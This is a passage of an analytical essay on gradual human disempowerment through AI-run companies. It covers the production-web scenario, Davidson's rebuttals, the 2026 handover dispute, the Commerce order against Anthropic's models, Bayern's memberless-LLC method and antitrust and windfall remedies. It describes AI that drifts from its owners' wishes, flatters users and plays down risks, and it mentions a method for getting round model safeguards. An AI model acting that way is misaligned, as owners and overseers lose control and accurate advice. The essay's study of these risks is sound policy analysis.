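David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper and used to lead a team at Anthropic, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said democracy spread because of competition between nations, since those that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies.

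Kulveit and colleagues expect the changes to reinforce one another. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and the media, and cultural admiration for automation makes it easier to hand more decisions to AI. None of this requires a sudden jump in AI ability or a power-seeking AI. They believe people could permanently lose their influence this way, and possibly die out.

The economist Anton Korinek had earlier described companies as artificial agents. In an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, he treats people and intelligent machines as similar in economic terms, because both supply labour and use up scarce resources to keep going, such as food for people and electricity for machines. He considers large technology companies the clearest existing example of artificially intelligent agents, because they use algorithms and data to do things no person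 could, and spend much of what they earn on improving themselves. According to the article, they spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. Anthropic alone now spends about that much on compute and infrastructure every six months.

Korinek worries that people will eventually have to compete with such agents for resources. Suppose a field yields $1,000 a year as farmland, but $5,000 if an AI company covers it with solar panels. The company will outbid the farmer, and if this happens to enough fields, food will become expensive. People who own land or shares in the AI company can still afford it, but people who have only their labour to sell may not be able to, especially if AI has pushed down their wages. Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz considered a future in which most people can no longer afford to live. Korinek also thinks technology could make everyone better off, given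 enough political will.

A weakness in his comparison is that people own the companies. Google's servers use electricity, but its profits go to shareholders, who spend them on food, houses and holidays. An economy "for the machines", as Korinek puts it, would require company profits to stop funding people's spending.

### Who would still own the companies

Readers of Critch's story raised the same objection. They asked why shareholders would end up with nothing, since shareholders want money they can spend, not endless production. An AI chief executive that really worked for them could automate everything, trade as fast as its rivals, and still pay out the profits.

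He replied that boards would give up control voluntarily. At first, the AI would meet the board regularly to check that it was doing what they wanted. The board would find that these meetings slowed the company down and would cancel them, even if the AI warned that its decisions would drift from their wishes. Every board might prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none would want to be the only one keeping them.

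His critics answered that an AI that pleases its owners day to day while drifting away from what they want is misaligned, and that researchers should fix the AI. He thinks alignment is a matter of degree and expects small losses to add up. If each of 100 successive changes preserved 99% of what the owners wanted, only about 37% would be left. But this assumes that nobody corrects the drift along the way, and an AI that is mostly aligned with its owners should help them correct it.

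The critics also argued that looking after people would cost too little to decide who wins. Suppose people and a group of machine-run companies start with equal wealth. The companies reinvest all their returns, while people spend 5% of theirs on themselves and reinvest the rest. By the time the companies have grown 10,000-fold, people's wealth has grown about 6,300-fold (10,000^0.95), though their share of the total has fallen from 50% to 39%.

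In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) makes a similar case against Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but points out that the income will go to the owners of capital, who by default are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. Owners could also ask AI to invest for them. Competition gives them no reason to let AI own the capital, because an owner can let AI run a company unsupervised and still collect the profit.

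Consumers would keep some control for the same reason. AI might make nearly all films, news and products, but if people have most of the money, companies will compete to sell them what they want. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, a 2015 Edge essay by the physicist Garrett Lisi, makes this argument more cheerfully. Lisi notes that corporations are already non-human and pursue their goals without love for anyone, yet mostly obey the law and make useful things. He argues that superintelligent machines would be expensive to run, so they would have to earn money by pleasing customers, and would do it better than people. He adds that this would last "at least for a while", and is more worried about superintelligent governments, which make their own laws.

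The third safeguard is good advice from AI. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and governments, and Davidson doesn't see why they would keep competing until they lost everything if truthful AI advisers were warning them. Such a small group, with many chances to reward cooperation or punish cheating, should be able to reach an agreement. He guesses that if researchers solve alignment, a future in which everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

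The researchers who wrote the disempowerment paper have answered several of these points. One of them thinks formal ownership may eventually give people little control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, an AI might manage a person's fortune without that person having any real influence over it. A reader objected that English kings lost much of their power through civil war, a beheading and an invasion, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

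Another argument is that people who live on investments are more vulnerable than people who work. A worker who loses all her savings can still earn a living, but an investor who loses hers after AI has taken over all the jobs depends entirely on the state. Rules can also keep ordinary people out of the best investments, as they did with Anthropic until it went public. Davidson's supporters replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they increase inequality among people but don't make AI richer than people.

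Their strongest reply is that culture partly creates the consumer preferences that Davidson treats as something companies must satisfy. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, it could change what people ask for, including how much control they want to keep. They also expect an institution's AI to serve the institution, whose interests can differ from those of its leaders. For example, a chief executive who wanted to shrink the company for the public good might find that its AI advisers consistently opposed the idea.

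Davidson tried to build the most convincing version of their scenario and found it stronger than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their models for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and they come to accept that it spends some resources on projects of its own. Those who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies, so they own less and less of the economy. This version requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, and he doubts it would, because millions of AI researchers would be working on the problem.

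In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback loops only make things worse, whereas new technologies have usually provoked resistance as well as enthusiasm. Jedlička expects movements for and against AI, uneven adoption across countries, and sudden reversals. The largest upheavals might even come before superintelligence, because people expect it to arrive.

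Resistance has already begun. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported in Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby. But a building is much easier to oppose than software that local companies adopt one department at a time. Resistance could also come too late if, as in the production web, people enjoy the cheap goods and don't object until they depend on the companies that make them.

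### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever give up such control. Without naming Anthropic, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman, who also didn't name Anthropic, had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for people's control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

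Three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. They compared the question to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

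She also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people, and suggested that AI might one day distribute resources according to what it thought worth rewarding in humans. But he said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

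Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, he compared government by AI to autocracy. He doubted that it would make faster or better decisions, and said people shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency even if it did. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its original report.

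He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with that criticism (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, 2026). The criticism is fair, since every company involved sells AI that takes over more and more work, and Altman had predicted in February that a superintelligence would do his job better than he does.

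Some of the disagreement comes from mistaking a prediction for a wish. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that people in AI safety very commonly expect a handover but don't all think it would be good. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, expect one and are trying to prevent it.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is harder to apply to companies, because a board could reasonably automate each of a manager's tasks. In the production web scenario, people lose control without anyone deciding to let AI govern, because companies automate one task after another, eventually including the decisions that shape the economy.

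Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models entirely on its own, and that people should keep supervising this work. He didn't specify how much of the work AI could safely do.

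## What law and governments could do about a dominant AI company

The clearest test so far of a government's power over an AI lab came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Investors had recently valued the company at more than $900 billion, according to Fortune.

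Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards because it is for the general public. The dispute was about a way around those safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes the government's side, as given by the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. According to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the method could help produce a cyberweapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which rival models could also find.

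Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that new rules normally require. Commerce had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the order: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground doesn't obviously justify the ban, which also covered Canadians.

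It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. A foreign user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Commerce issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests Commerce could cite the risk of distillation by foreign labs, but describes this argument as weak too.

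An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted it a week later, much sooner than a court would normally have ruled. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Fable 5 came back online on 1 July, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the arrangement as a fragile truce.

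### Testing that labs can't easily refuse

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing powerful models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

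In practice a lab would find it hard to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wide launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call this licensing in all but name, though the two think tanks are on opposite sides of American politics. The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism, since a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. Outsiders can't check for this, because the administration had not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*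 (2026).

The speed of the June order is the most discouraging part for a lab that hoped to outgrow its government. Commerce took away Anthropic's best products in an evening, while a company that doubled its output every year would still need about a decade to go from 0.1% to half of world output. A government can also withhold the land, electricity, chips and building permits that a growing company would need. China's chip shortage shows how much export controls can slow a capable company.

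But the order mainly affected sales. Anthropic's American employees could apparently have gone on using both models, and a lab that had kept its best model secret would have had nothing to withdraw. The testing framework also misses models that a lab never plans to release, because its 30 days are counted back from a planned release. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. Such rules could cover what a lab does with AI that it never sells.

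The government also lacks milder measures. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials had only blunt tools when the security concern arose. The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposal in Congress, would require leading AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. A separate bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities or security breaches to the Commerce Department, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act.

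### Who may legally run a company

Company law already requires some human involvement. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every corporate director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person.

These rules apply to the board but let it follow an AI's advice on nearly every decision, as people at Andon Labs did when an agent advised them to fire an employee at Andon Market. Delaware directors must make an honest effort to oversee the company, and British directors must exercise independent judgement, so a board that approved everything without reading it would break the law. However, shareholders are best placed to sue, and they have little reason to do so while the AI is making them money.

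The American law professor Shawn Bayern argues that even the human board is optional. He proposed the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) and defended it in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019). It relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American type of company whose owners, called members, can write almost any rules they like. The method has four steps:

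1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement, its private rulebook, under which it does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and any computers it needs to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The program then controls a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model act under which a company dissolves after 90 days without members. But an operating agreement can change this default, as Bayern explains in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019). New York allows 180 days or another period set by the agreement.

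The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". He also expects courts to reject a result that legislators never intended. Bayern answers that the same law explicitly allows a period without members, so the definition can't rule out a memberless LLC.

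He also offers two alternatives in case a court disagrees. The founder could set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could recruit as members 1,000 people who barely know one another, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. At most 980 could then agree to a change, so the program would stay in charge. Only one state would have to accept these methods, because other states generally leave a company's internal rules to the state that registered it.

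LoPucki (2018), another law professor, accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* that Bayern's method works, but thinks human survival may depend on rejecting it. No court appears to have ruled on a company of this kind. Such a company would also face practical problems, since American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it.

A bigger obstacle is that the founder has little reason to leave, since anyone who leaves a profitable LLC gives up the profits. An owner who wants an AI to run the business can already legally stay on as the only member, collect the money and never interfere. So closing Bayern's loophole would do little to prevent the production web, because the companies in it all have human shareholders and boards.

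Some American states have started to legislate anyway. Utah passed a law in 2024 that stops its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. This may not affect Bayern's method, because the legal person is the LLC and the program only directs it. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers, directors or managers, but human managers could still follow an AI's advice on everything.

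### The East India Company

A company has taken over and even governed large parts of an economy before. The English crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1765 the company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the early 1800s it had an army of about 200,000.

The British state took control of the East India Company slowly. In 1773 Parliament lent the company £1.4 million to save it from bankruptcy and began to regulate it in return. A government board started supervising its rule in India in 1784. Parliament ended its monopoly on Indian trade in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over the government of India only in 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857 and 85 years after Parliament first regulated the company.

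Shareholders did well out of this. Parliament had guaranteed them £630,000 a year, paid from Indian taxes, and the payments continued until 1874. In the 16 years after the company lost its power, they received about £10 million on stock with a face value of £6 million. A government can take control of a company without taking its owners' wealth, as Britain did here.

The East India Company most closely resembles an AI firm in how hard it was to supervise. A letter from London could take six months to reach Calcutta, so the company's directors usually learned of a war after their employees had started it. Owners of an AI-run company might also learn of decisions too late, because the AI managers would act in seconds and know far more than the owners did. The British state was slow to restrain the East India Company partly because it benefited from the company. From 1767 the company paid the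 government £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares.

The differences between the East India Company and the leading AI labs mostly favour today's governments. The company conquered territory where Britain had no police or courts, while the labs have their offices and most of their data centres inside a powerful state. The labs also have no soldiers, and they have close competitors, whereas for two centuries British merchants could trade legally with India only through the company.

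### Standard Oil and the speed of antitrust

Standard Oil is a better guide to what courts can do. Within about a decade of its founding in 1870, it refined roughly 90% of America's oil. It used its size to get secret discounts from railways, so its rivals paid more to ship the same product. A lab that reserved most of the world's AI chips could put competitors at a similar disadvantage.

In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the Standard Oil trust, but the owners reorganised the business under New Jersey's more permissive laws. The federal government sued in November 1906, and in May 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34 parts. By then competition from new oilfields had reduced its share of refining to around 65%. Rockefeller received shares in all 34 companies and became richer as the share prices rose.

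Four and a half years was tolerable in the oil industry, but it could be far too long for a company that doubled its output every year. Suppose such a company produced 5% of the world's output when the government sued, and the rest of the economy grew at 3%. When the court ruled, its share would be about 51%:

(0.05 / 0.95) × (2 / 1.03)^4.5 ≈ 1.04, or 51% of the total

Modern cases are no faster. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025, when he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The department had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped that demand in March 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says DOJ Proposal to Monitor Google’s AI Investments Would Harm Competition*. Judges can order a company to stop doing something while a case continues, but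 they are reluctant to do so before hearing the evidence.

American antitrust law doesn't forbid a monopoly that a company wins by having a better product. Prosecutors have to show that the company used unfair methods to gain or keep its position. A superintelligent company that outperformed everyone might never break this law.

An AI lab would be easier to split than an oil company in one way, because its best model, unlike a refinery, can be copied. A court could order the lab to give every successor a full copy and divide the data centres and staff among them. The successors would start out equally capable, so none could charge much more than the others. But their copies of the model would also make similar decisions, so they might keep a price-fixing agreement better than the rival agents in Andon Labs' vending tests did.

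Antitrust law can also obstruct attempts to slow AI down. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the leading labs to slow their progress together for safety reasons, and his main rivals said the same day that they agreed. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that subscribers to the labs' chatbots then sued the four companies, arguing that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions.

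### Taxing or owning the windfall

A government could let a dominant company keep growing and take part of the money. An ordinary profit tax would raise very little from the AI labs today, because they are losing money. If one of them made $1 trillion a year in profit, the US federal rate of 21% would bring in $210 billion. The company would try to pay less, perhaps by assigning its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, as technology and drug companies have done with their patents.

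In 2020 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous future profits. Payments would depend on how large the profits are compared with world output. For example, a company might pay nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on the part between 1% and 10%.

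| Annual profit | Share of world output | Annual payment |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | Nothing |
| $261 billion (Nvidia's current rate) | 0.2% | $1.4 billion |
| $6 trillion | 5% | $971 billion |

The last payment would come to about $117 for every person alive. Making a promise like this costs a company almost nothing, since the profits are unlikely, and it may win the company some goodwill. For the same reason, the company will be most tempted to get out of the promise when it becomes valuable.

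OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it abolished the cap as part of a restructuring, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the shares instead. That stake is worth a great deal, but OpenAI changed its arrangement for sharing a windfall before any windfall arrived. A windfall clause would therefore need an outside party with the right to enforce it in court.

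Altman suggested a compulsory version in a 2021 essay. Each year, large companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and the fund would pay every adult citizen. At its first-day valuation of $1.8 trillion, Anthropic would owe $45 billion in shares for one year, even though it is still making a loss. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own 22% of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975^10) and half after about 27. A company that grew very fast could become dominant long before the public owned much of it, although even a small stake would then be worth a lot.

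Governments can also buy shares, as the United States did in August 2025 when it took about 10% of Intel. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained a claim on future profits but very little control. If AI firms came to earn most of the economy's income, public ownership would give the public a share of it. It would help people direct an economy they no longer understood only if the state used its votes and had people or trustworthy AI able to judge what the firms were doing.

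A state that owned much of a dominant company would also profit from its high prices, so it would have less reason to encourage competitors. If most public revenue came from that company, the government would depend less on its citizens, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Governments that need the company

All these remedies assume that a government is free to act, as the US government clearly thought it was in early 2026. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the government six months to phase out Anthropic's tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The government could drop Anthropic because a rival, OpenAI, sold something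 nearly as good and signed its own contract with the Pentagon almost immediately.

The choice would be much harder with a single leading supplier. Suppose attackers find 100 serious software flaws a month. The leading lab's AI lets defenders repair 95 of them in time, while the next best model would let them repair only 60. If the government shut the leading lab down, the number of flaws left open each month would rise from 5 to 40.

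The June episode contained a mild form of this problem. The Commerce Department's first concession was to let organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. About 200 firms, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, had been using Mythos before the order. Rozenshtein says the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. Trump's executive order is likely to deepen this dependence, since it directs officials to help hospitals, banks and utilities get access to the most capable models to defend themselves.

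Officials may also be unable to judge whether a company is dangerous. The Commerce Department's testing centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, but Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that it has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the labs (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Experts who don't depend on the labs are hard to find. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic shares to lead the centre but lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

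A government can reduce its dependence on a dominant AI company while it still has a choice. It could split important work between at least two suppliers and require each to deposit a copy of its model, which the government could run if the supplier refused to cooperate or had to close. The government would need its own data centres and engineers to run the copy, which would go out of date within months if the supplier stopped providing new versions.

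Most governments are in a weaker position than the American one. They can tax or ban an AI product within their borders, but they have no authority over the company that makes it, and a ban might hurt their own businesses more than it hurts that company. In June, customers in every other country lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington, and their governments had no say in when access was restored.
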